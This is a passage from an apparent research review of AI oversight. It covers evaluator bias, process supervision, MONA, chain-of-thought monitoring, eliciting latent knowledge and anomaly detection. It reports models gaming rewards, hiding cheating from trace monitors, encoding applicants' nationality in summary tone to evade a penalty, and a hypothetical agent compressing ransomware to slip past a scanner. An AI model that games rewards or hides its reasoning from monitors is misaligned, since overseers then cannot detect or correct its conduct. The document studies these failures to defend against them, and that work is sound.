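The labels cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third, but false alarms in the three open-weight models still rose as the accounts became more thorough. Chen and colleagues also sorted the evaluators' reasons for 934 false alarms. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the evaluator couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and this reason disappeared with labels. About half of the remaining false alarms came from evaluators treating a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. Two people checked a sample of the sorting and mostly agreed with it, but an evaluator's stated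 reason may not be what caused its verdict.

The length of the account doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 98% of the correct recommendations when they came with the second most thorough account and 96% when they came with the longest. Its reported confidence didn't help identify these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B was 15.7 points less confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, so a company could send that model's less confident rejections to someone else to check.

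Every account was a template, and evaluators could always see the evidence against a wrong recommendation. The study's 4,551 judgments therefore can't show whether a thorough account would make evaluators less likely to find a fault they had to search for, or whether a true record of the work would have caused as many false alarms.

The accounts in this experiment are more like Cai and colleagues' vacuous explanations than their plausible ones. A template stating that the assistant checked the price and found it satisfactory adds a claim but no new reason to believe it, whereas a justification that describes what a chart shows gives the judge something that sounds like evidence. This may be why thorough accounts made evaluators stricter in this experiment while plausible explanations made them more lenient in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but the instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues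 told their evaluators that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

### Changing only the name of the source

Information about origin can be as brief as a label saying who wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) rate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. The models saw some statements without a source and others with a label attributing them to another AI model or a person of a given nationality. The study collected 192,000 ratings, or 40 per statement.

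The four models largely agreed with one another when the statements had no labels, but their ratings diverged when labels were added. All four agreed less with a statement when the label attributed it to a Chinese person, and the effect was largest in Deepseek Reasoner, a model developed by a Chinese company.

The researchers chose the labels themselves, so the labels gave no information about the quality of the statements. An evaluator that rates the same text differently because of such a label is wrong in at least one of the ratings. But many of the topics have no agreed answer, so hits and false alarms can't be counted. The experiment shows that a label changes the verdicts of AI judges, but it doesn't measure how many more errors they make as a result.

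A true label can still be useful if the evaluator knows the source's track record. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, knowing which ones came from a search helped the evaluator because most of the bad plans were among them. A model that reacts to a nationality is instead applying an association from its training, and nobody has checked whether that association predicts anything about the text. A company could avoid this by hiding the name while the model judges the plan, then setting the acceptance threshold according to how earlier plans from that source turned out.

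### What separates the gains from the harms

The largest gains came from showing evaluators recorded reasoning, in the experiments by Baker and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. But recorded reasoning, and not just advocacy, can mislead evaluators. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the small monitor was misled by reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, which may have been an accurate record of a biased process. In the image experiment, traces written with the answer did as much harm as justifications written afterwards.

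A better test is whether the text would have been different if the answer had been bad. When a model copies a user's guess, its reasoning often mentions the guess, whereas a model that solves the problem has no reason to rely on it, so the reasoning helps distinguish the two cases. GPT-5.4 mini could write equally plausible explanations for right and wrong answers, so the explanations didn't help most judges tell them apart. Recorded reasoning is more likely to pass the test because it can contain doubts, such as the one about the 1957 date in the Toyota example, which a provider's summary may remove. The value of the reasoning also depends on what the evaluator is asked, because reasoning often reveals what influenced an answer but reveals a factual mistake only if the model detected a problem or made an error that the evaluator can spot.

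Reasoning usually misled stronger evaluators less. It rarely misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it caused few additional false alarms in the two Claude Opus models. But it isn't clear which kind of strength protects an evaluator. Chen and colleagues note that the two Opus models come from the same developer, so the result could be due to its training methods or to the models' ability. In the image experiment, being good at the task wasn't enough to protect a judge. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly on its own, the best result of the 14 judges, but it rejected only 30% to 33% of wrong answers when it read explanations, down from 41% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 47% correctly, yet it was one of the two judges that improved with explanations.

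A strong evaluator can also fail on hard material. Li and colleagues used a jury that included GPT-5.4 to check analyses of security flaws. The jury had a reference answer but marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a text in memory, would make a program reserve too little space. The space was sufficient because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. When the researchers required the jury to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, it marked almost no analysis as correct. Asking for more rigour can therefore make an evaluator stricter without making its verdicts reliable. The jury always saw the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning caused these errors.

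How visible a fault is affects which kind of error the added text causes. The restaurant evaluators could see the evidence and already caught nearly every fault, so thorough accounts could do little except increase false alarms. The image judges caught fewer than half of the wrong answers to begin with. They had the picture, but many couldn't read it well enough to contradict a confident description. Howe and Carroll's small monitor recognised the violations but then accepted an excuse for them, so a visible fault doesn't always prevent leniency. Chen and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with hidden faults, which would show whether the same account that makes an evaluator too strict about visible faults makes it too lenient about hidden ones.

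These results suggest treating reasoning as a possible reason to reject an output but not as a reason to excuse a fault. An evaluator would judge the output alone, then read the reasoning, and reject the output if it found a problem at either step. Reading the reasoning then couldn't undo the detection of a fault, so the reversals in Howe and Carroll's experiment couldn't occur. The evaluator could also use an admission that appears only in the reasoning. None of these experiments tested this rule, and its false-alarm rate would be at least as high as that of the stricter of the two readings, which is 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B with unlabelled reviews and the most thorough account. An evaluator that raises this many false alarms after reading an account would do better to judge the output alone.

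## Rewarding the process instead of the result

In most of the experiments above, an evaluator judged a model's reasoning, but the verdict wasn't used to change the model. Developers can also use such verdicts in training to reward a model for the steps it takes. If this process supervision works, the model won't learn to make plans whose problems evaluators could find only by knowing how the plans were produced. But training on a model's written reasoning also changes how the model writes that reasoning.

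### The argument for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in 2022 on behalf of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system in whatever way improves the final result. At the other, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each one.

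Their example is a system that works out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system would look for studies and check whether each one was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled that person, and how high its risk of bias was. It would then discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A supervisor can check whether a study was randomised without knowing whether iron will help. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

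Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to have two benefits. It would work where results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts that cover several decades, and it would leave no measure of the outcome for a system to game. The second benefit is smaller than it sounds, because a supervisor's opinion of a step is also a score, and a system can learn to produce steps that merely look good.

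Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers can do better on almost any single measure by training the whole system on the result instead of supervising the process. But the parts then drift from the jobs people gave them, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject changes that blurred the roles of its parts. A commenter asked why the people maintaining such a system would include that rule when they would be under strong pressure to improve the results. One reply was that a system tuned only for results may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which its maintainers would want to avoid.

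### Early tests on mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the school-level problems mentioned earlier. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning contained a wrong step.

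In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model rewarded only for its final answers worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". It still reached the correct answer of 12, so a grader with only the answer key would have rewarded the solution despite the false statement.

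Each model in the table wrote 96 solutions per problem. Either a majority vote or a reward model (one trained to score solutions) then chose among them.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
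| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers therefore produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, with far less human input, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. The fifth row complicates the case for rewarding steps, because a model that had first imitated human solutions kept its reasoning about as sound when the later rewards depended only on the answer. The figures for faulty reasoning are also noisy. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both human raters must agree on an error and 22.8% if one is enough.

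The predictions of the reward model trained on final answers agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured result. Manipulating users, for instance, may raise the satisfaction they report. Uesato and colleagues advise rewarding results where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and rewarding the process otherwise.

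In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained the evaluator but not the generator. People labelled 800,000 solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. The steps came from 75,000 solutions to harder problems, from the MATH collection. The labellers spent most of their effort on wrong solutions that the current version of the evaluator rated highly, since these reveal its mistakes. The finished evaluator estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step scores 0.82, but if one step gets only 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

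For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. A larger search is more likely to include a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly, so the growing lead suggests that step labels made the model less prone to this error.

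The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the large step-trained model also scored higher, at 72.9% against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. All these tests measured correct final answers, and the generator was never trained to score well with the reward model, so they don't show what a generator would learn from that training.

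### Cheaper labels and what they measure

Human labels for steps are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have since looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common one, which a system called Math-Shepherd introduced. A program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times and scores the step by the share of endings that reach the right answer. If six of eight endings are right, the step scores 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

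Sampled endings are easy to produce, but they change what a label means. A human label records that someone understood the step and found it sound, while a sampled label records that the step tends to lead to a good result. If a trick earns a high score, its first step will get a high label too. This is hard to avoid for agents, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers estimate an action's worth from eventual outcomes.

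The same paper objects that a learned judge of steps is as opaque, and as easy to game, as a learned judge of results. It proposes having a program check each step against fixed rules, which is possible only where someone can write such rules. Step-level reward models have also had trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing ones generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models that were simply prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

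### MONA

Some bad plans consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans even if the overseer would never recognise one. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment returns an immediate reward, if there is one.
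3. The overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
4. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that action using only the sum of these two numbers. Rewards from later steps affect only the later choices.

If r is the immediate reward and A the overseer's approval, the two methods choose the action at step i to maximise

ordinary reinforcement learning: r_i + expected value of (r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + … + r_T)

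MONA: r_i + A_i

Ordinary training often gives later rewards less weight, but this version leaves that weighting out. With MONA, any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's approval, so the agent gains nothing from a plan whose later payoff the overseer doesn't foresee.

In one environment, a model first writes ten tests for a programming task and then writes a program that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they cover. Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word. The model could write ten tests with words like "cat" and "dog", each with one vowel. All ten tests would be correct, but a program that always returns 1 would pass them.

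Suppose these tests earn the full score of 1 and the useless program earns another 1, for a total of 2. Ten varied tests also earn 1, but the model's honest program passes only seven of them, for a total of 1.7. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it favours the one-vowel tests by 0.3. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 1, because the program's score doesn't count towards the reward for writing the tests.

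Training then rewards neither rigging the tests nor varying them, so the model relies on whatever habits it already had. If one-vowel tests were also easier to get right, MONA would favour them too.

In the experiment, ordinary training taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to write overly simple tests. The model received more reward than it did under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

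In a second environment, which concerns written records more directly, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality.

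The ordinary model had signaled each applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same finances, it warned that the income left very little to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

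In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before training. The reward for good decisions was therefore enough to produce a hidden code without the penalty.

MONA fails if approval depends on what happened after the step being approved. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from a summary, then basing the summary's approval on how that decision scored. The model learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. They therefore rule out step labels computed from sampled endings, including Math-Shepherd's.

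The method also leaves several kinds of failure untouched.

- A single step can cheat. In the programming environment, the model can read its ten tests and write a program that stores the ten answers.
- The agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the step in front of it. Letting it explain its action first can make this easier.
- An overseer can approve a trick unknowingly. If it relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the coded nationality, foresee a high score and bid up the approval without mentioning the code.
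- The agent may have picked up a tendency to cheat from other training. MONA doesn't remove it.

Developers also have to make the steps small enough to judge, and they lose good plans that the overseer can't follow. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a play on move 37 of the second game that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered closer monitoring sufficient.

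### Penalising what the trace reveals

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, whose monitor comparison appeared in the previous section, tried what seems an obvious application of process supervision. They used a monitor to penalise the model whenever its reasoning trace mentioned cheating. The model learned to keep its intention to cheat out of the trace and went on cheating without the monitor flagging it.

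Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Training penalizes only the cheating that the monitor detects. Undetected cheating keeps its full reward, so it becomes more common.

Anwar and colleagues studied the effect in a mathematics task with a deliberately flawed checker, which accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. They kept only hard problems, which a small reference model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, and hinted at the flaw in the model's instructions. A monitor read the model's reasoning but not its answer, and judged whether the model was exploiting the flaw. The model and the monitor were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

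The reasoning became misleading even when the reward depended only on the checker, with no penalty for admitting the trick. The model wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative number. One likely reason is that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for the answer reinforces everything written before it. If a model happens to cheat after some innocent-looking algebra, the reward makes it more likely to write such algebra before cheating again.

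Adding a reward for monitor-approved reasoning slowed the spread of cheating but made the monitor even less accurate. In a programming task where the model could cheat by storing the answers to two visible tests, cheating declined for about the first 400 training steps. The model then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. A developer who had stopped training at step 400 would have thought the method worked.

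### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is a reward for the connection between a trace and its output, whatever the output is. The model writes 16 traces for a problem. For each one, a program computes how likely the model is to give its answer after that trace, and how likely it is to give the same answer after the 16 traces on average:

reward = ln P(answer | its own trace) − ln (average of P(answer | trace) over all 16 traces)

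This estimates the mutual information between trace and output, the quantity used in the theory section to bound what a trace can reveal. (The researchers also divide the estimate by the answer's length and cap the result.) Suppose the model answers −1, which has a probability of 30% after the average trace. If the model's own trace contains ordinary algebra that leaves the probability at 30%, the reward is zero. If the trace mentions that any negative number will pass, the probability might rise to 90%, which makes the reward ln 3, or about 1.1. An honest solution with the same probabilities would get the same reward.

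The formula therefore rewards the model for making its cheating visible, rather than penalising the cheating itself. The monitor's reward can then discourage the cheating that the monitor detects. With both rewards, cheating never became established in the mathematics task, and the model unlearned it in the programming task. In a third task, translating mathematical statements into Lean, cheating became less common but didn't disappear. In the first two tasks, the monitor became about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward the model directly for traces that led the monitor to the right verdict.

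A separate measure shows that a thorough-looking trace proves little. GPT-5.4-mini rated how completely each trace covered the path to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the mathematics task, adding the monitor's reward raised this rating from 2.13 to 3.27 even though the monitor became less accurate. Adding the mutual-information reward raised it slightly more, to 3.33, so developers who tracked only this rating would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

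A model could game the new reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, on graduate-level science questions. When they told the model in its instructions that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its traces stated the answer at least twice, up from 4%. The reward rose only modestly, because an answer that is likely after every trace gets no reward for being likely after its own. The judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grading in about 1% of cases.

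In the same test, the model trained with the mutual-information reward answered 81.6% of the questions correctly under ordinary instructions, compared with 91.4% for a model trained only on the task. But it answered at least 90% correctly under both sets of instructions that described the grading, so the reward may not explain the gap.

The reward also doesn't specify what the trace should reveal. A model could earn it by describing features of the output that have nothing to do with cheating, as in the earlier example of a trace that mentions only the choice between Python and Java.

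### Teaching models to disclose

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, aimed at the relevant information directly. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except for an addition to one of them, such as a tentative answer, a missing medical finding, or pressure to give a wrong answer. They then trained models in three ways to describe how the addition affected them:

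- Imitation of fixed examples. A copy of the model received extra instructions to describe the addition's role, and the model learned from the copy's filtered responses without getting those instructions.
- Reinforcement learning, with rewards from AI judges that assessed the trace and the answer separately.
- Guidance on the model's own responses, again from a copy with extra information.

The researchers first had to fix the usual way of scoring monitors, which the looped-model experiment in the previous section also used. In that section's example, at least three of four correct answers were due to the cue, and a monitor that flagged two of the four scored 67%. That score is right only if both flags fall on answers the cue caused. If one falls on the answer the model would have given anyway, the monitor has detected only one of the three, or 33%.

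In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the answer in question with and without the cue, R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and h the share of such answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. The share of cue-caused answers that the monitor detects then lies between

(h + R − 1)/R and h/R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. The usual score is the upper limit. Looped models whose monitor scored near 100% may therefore have been less transparent than their scores suggest.

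Fu and colleagues multiplied each limit by the share of unaffected responses that the monitor correctly left alone, so a monitor that flags everything no longer gets full marks. On twelve tasks, all three methods generally improved both the upper and lower scores. In one exception, the third method raised the upper score for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 12.45 points on logic questions but reduced the lower score by 6.22, so it isn't clear that the monitor detected more.

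This training rewards a model for being honest about an influence, whereas Baker and colleagues' method penalized that honesty. However, the researchers planted every influence, so they knew what the model should disclose. A developer usually doesn't know which shortcut a model has found, so the results don't show that a model trained this way would admit to a shortcut it found on its own.

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at each step and made it answer immediately, so that they did not have to rely on its account of its reasons. They wrote each change of answer back into the trace after a marker. Models trained on these traces then reported their current answer as they worked. These models did at least as well as before on all three tasks, and one model's score on competition mathematics rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

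In a game with forbidden squares, a rule-based monitor read the marked answers and substituted the latest safe move whenever the model settled on an unsafe one. This raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. Monitors based on language models struggled to identify unsafe moves, and the successful monitor used rules written for this game, so most plans would be harder to check. The markers also show what the model would do at each point, but not why.

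### Keeping graders away from the trace

Developers can avoid some of these problems by never rewarding the trace. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that the graders scoring a model's work during training don't see its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning may give higher marks for persuasive arguments, as many of the judges in the previous section did. Training would then make the reasoning more persuasive, even if nobody meant to reward that.

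The practice conflicts with the original form of process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps themselves. Developers who follow it can still reward individual actions, as MONA does, but they can't directly discourage a bad line of thought they find in a trace. The practice also offers only partial protection, since rewarding results alone was enough to make the written record misleading in the loan and mathematics experiments.

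Activity logs are also vulnerable to this problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which a scanner of outgoing code detects. Training the agent against the scanner might teach it to evade detection by compressing the code. The log would still be accurate, but the evaluator would find it harder to read.

If a trace reveals cheating, developers can repair the task instead of penalising the trace. In the mathematics experiment, they would reject wrong negative answers and train again, which removes the reward for the trick without rewarding the model for leaving it out of the trace. Repairs still create some pressure towards traces that hide cheating, because developers fix the tricks that traces reveal while hidden ones survive. This pressure is weaker than the pressure from penalising every trace, but it grows with each round of repairs.

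Penalising a model for flagged traces can make an unflagged trace weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model cheats in 300 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its traces flags 80% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones. Of the 725 runs it doesn't flag, 60 involve cheating, or about 8%. The developers then penalise flagged traces. Cheating falls to 200 runs, but the monitor now flags only 10% of them, and still 5% of the honest runs. Of the 940 runs it doesn't flag, 180 involve cheating, or about 19%, more than twice the earlier share. An evaluator who has only the trace therefore needs to know whether the developers trained the model on its traces.

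## Checking whether a plan was produced by the usual internal computation

Training can lead a model to write reasoning that hides what it is doing, as in the loan and mathematics experiments. An evaluator could look instead at the numerical activity from which the model computes both its reasoning and its plan. Nobody can read this activity like a text, which was the objection to Christiano's first remedy for informed oversight, but the evaluator may not need to understand it. If good plans usually come from one kind of internal activity, the evaluator could check whether a new plan came from the same kind, and examine it more closely if it didn't. That would be one way to establish that an AI had made a plan "in the normal way", as Rohin Shah put it.

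### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI operates its locks and other machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a proposed series of actions. People rate such videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video should get the best rating.

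Two different plans can show raters the same video of a diamond. In one, the machinery stops a thief and the diamond stays where it is. In the other, the thief takes the diamond while the camera films a picture of it. Extra cameras would help until the AI found actions that fooled all of them, and Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to depend on staying ahead of the AI in this way.

The predictor must take the picture into account to predict the second video, so the fact that the raters lack must be somewhere in its computation. Extracting that fact is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

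The obvious method is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People would train it on simple cases where they know whether the diamond is safe. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Training can't distinguish the two if people label every case correctly, and it favours the simulator if they make mistakes, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. If a plan fools people into believing the diamond is safe, the simulator also answers that it is safe.

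### Looking for the usual reason

Christiano described a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, in a 2022 post, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and people are sure that it is really there.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation leads it to predict a diamond in these cases. For instance, the model may represent an object that stays put and reflects light into the camera.
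3. For a new plan that also leads to a predicted diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect, even if nobody can tell what is wrong with it.

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of the video. The picture still doesn't change, but the reason is now that the thief matched the copy to the original, and not, as in the trusted cases, that the diamond itself stayed the same.

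Step 2 is the hardest. A large network is too messy for anyone to prove that it will predict a diamond, so ARC needed a looser notion of explanation that a computer could still apply. In 2022 it didn't have a satisfactory one. ARC also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

Even with explanations, the trusted cases may include a little unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. Any set of causes that together account for no more than ε of the trusted cases could then be the bad ones, and the evaluator flags any new case that depends on such a cause. The table applies this rule to made-up figures.

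| Why the diamond appeared on camera | Share of trusted cases | Flagged if ε is 0.25% | Flagged if ε is 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% | No | No |
| The lock held | 4.7% | No | No |
| A guard arrived in time | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

With the larger ε, the evaluator raises a false alarm whenever a guard saves the diamond. The smaller ε avoids this, but it is safe only if the people who collected the trusted cases can be sure that tampering was that rare.

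### Telling harm from harmless novelty

No choice of ε stops the evaluator from flagging a good plan that works for a reason absent from the trusted cases. Suppose that nobody tried to rob the vault while people were collecting the trusted cases, and the AI later stops a thief with an ingenious defence. The diamond is then on camera for a new reason, just as it would be after tampering, so the evaluator flags the defence as well as the tampering. ARC acknowledged that the method might work too well in this sense. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, thought that the typical important case was one where people want an AI to act for unusual reasons. People would most want an AI's help with plans that they couldn't have made themselves.

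ARC replied that the restriction may be less limiting than it seems, since an AI could use methods that no person understands as long as the last steps, from the diamond to the camera, stay the same. It added that in some uses, such as catching a system that starts to work against its operators, people could accept having everything new flagged and examine each case.

The third reply, which ARC considered the most important, uses a second sensor. Say the diamond sits on a plate that registers its weight. If the diamond is still there, its presence explains both the picture and the weight, whether nobody came or the AI fended off a thief. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake the two readings separately. The evaluator would therefore check whether the readings agree for the usual reason, which they still do after a clever defence but not after tampering. ARC thought this could work for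 simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

The method can also miss a bad plan. A system might have written good plans in the trusted cases because they scored well, and now write a bad plan because it scores well. Described this broadly, its reason hasn't changed. ARC hoped that a finer description would separate the two. In the trusted cases, the system's answers would vary with what it had worked out about the world, while its choice to answer honestly stayed constant. In the later case, its answers would vary with its strategy.

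### How researchers measure unusual activity

Without ARC's explanations, experimenters use a statistical description of the activity in trusted cases. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If a is the list of activity values for a new case, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the values in the trusted cases, then

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Suppose that two values each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 1, the distance is about 1. If one equals 1 and the other −1, the distance is about 4.5, because that combination is very unusual even though each value is ordinary by itself.

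Studies usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Under the bell-curve model from the first section,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back to a probability. The next table shows what this means for an evaluator who has 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad, and sets the detector to catch 40 of the bad ones.

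| AUROC | d′ | Good plans rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 416 |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 253 |
| 0.94 | 2.20 | 83 |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 19 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 sounds good, but about six of every seven plans it rejected here would be fine.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a test in which the same answer can come from two different processes. It trained language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. A question might be whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than 400,000 inhabitants. Bob's rule is sometimes right, so both processes often give the same answer.

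The detector learns what normal activity looks like from trusted, easy Alice questions. It then has to pick out the Bob questions from a mix of hard Alice and hard Bob questions. The hard Alice questions test whether the detector wrongly flags harmless novelty, because they differ from the easy ones but the model still answers them in the usual way.

The first results, from 2023, were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could have achieved this by noticing whether the name was Alice or Bob. The researchers therefore used 16 names for Alice's behaviour and 16 for Bob's, and tested the detector on names that weren't in its trusted cases. This made the task harder on several question sets.

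Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, ran this version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral, the best detector that judged each case on its own had an average AUROC of 0.85 (an earlier EleutherAI update reported 0.87). Access to the whole batch of unlabelled test cases raised this to 0.94, probably because the Bob cases resemble one another and form a group. For Llama, the figures were only 0.76 and 0.79.

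The results differ greatly between question sets, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, followed by the AUROC of the best one.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86, best 1.00 | 0.93, best 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89, best 1.00 | 0.92, best 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91, best 0.99 | 0.49, best 0.58 |
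| Sentiment of a text | 0.49, best 0.76 | 0.53, best 0.74 |

The best figures overstate the detectors' performance, since the researchers could identify the best detector only because they knew which cases were Bob's. On some other sets, though not the two in the lower half of the table, Llama had hardly learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. In the population questions, the right answer was always yes in the easy Alice cases and always no in the hard ones. This shift could mislead a detector, though the detectors for Mistral still worked. The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment questions, where both models had learned the quirk but the average detector did no better than guessing.

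The cases where Alice and Bob give the same answer come closest to testing whether knowing a plan's origin helps, because an evaluator who saw only the answer couldn't tell which of the two it came from. In these cases, the best detector with access to the batch had an AUROC of 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama, so the model's internal activity contained information that the answer lacked. That information may not have been about how the model reached the answer. The model had learned during training which names belonged with Bob, and its activity may have reflected only that.

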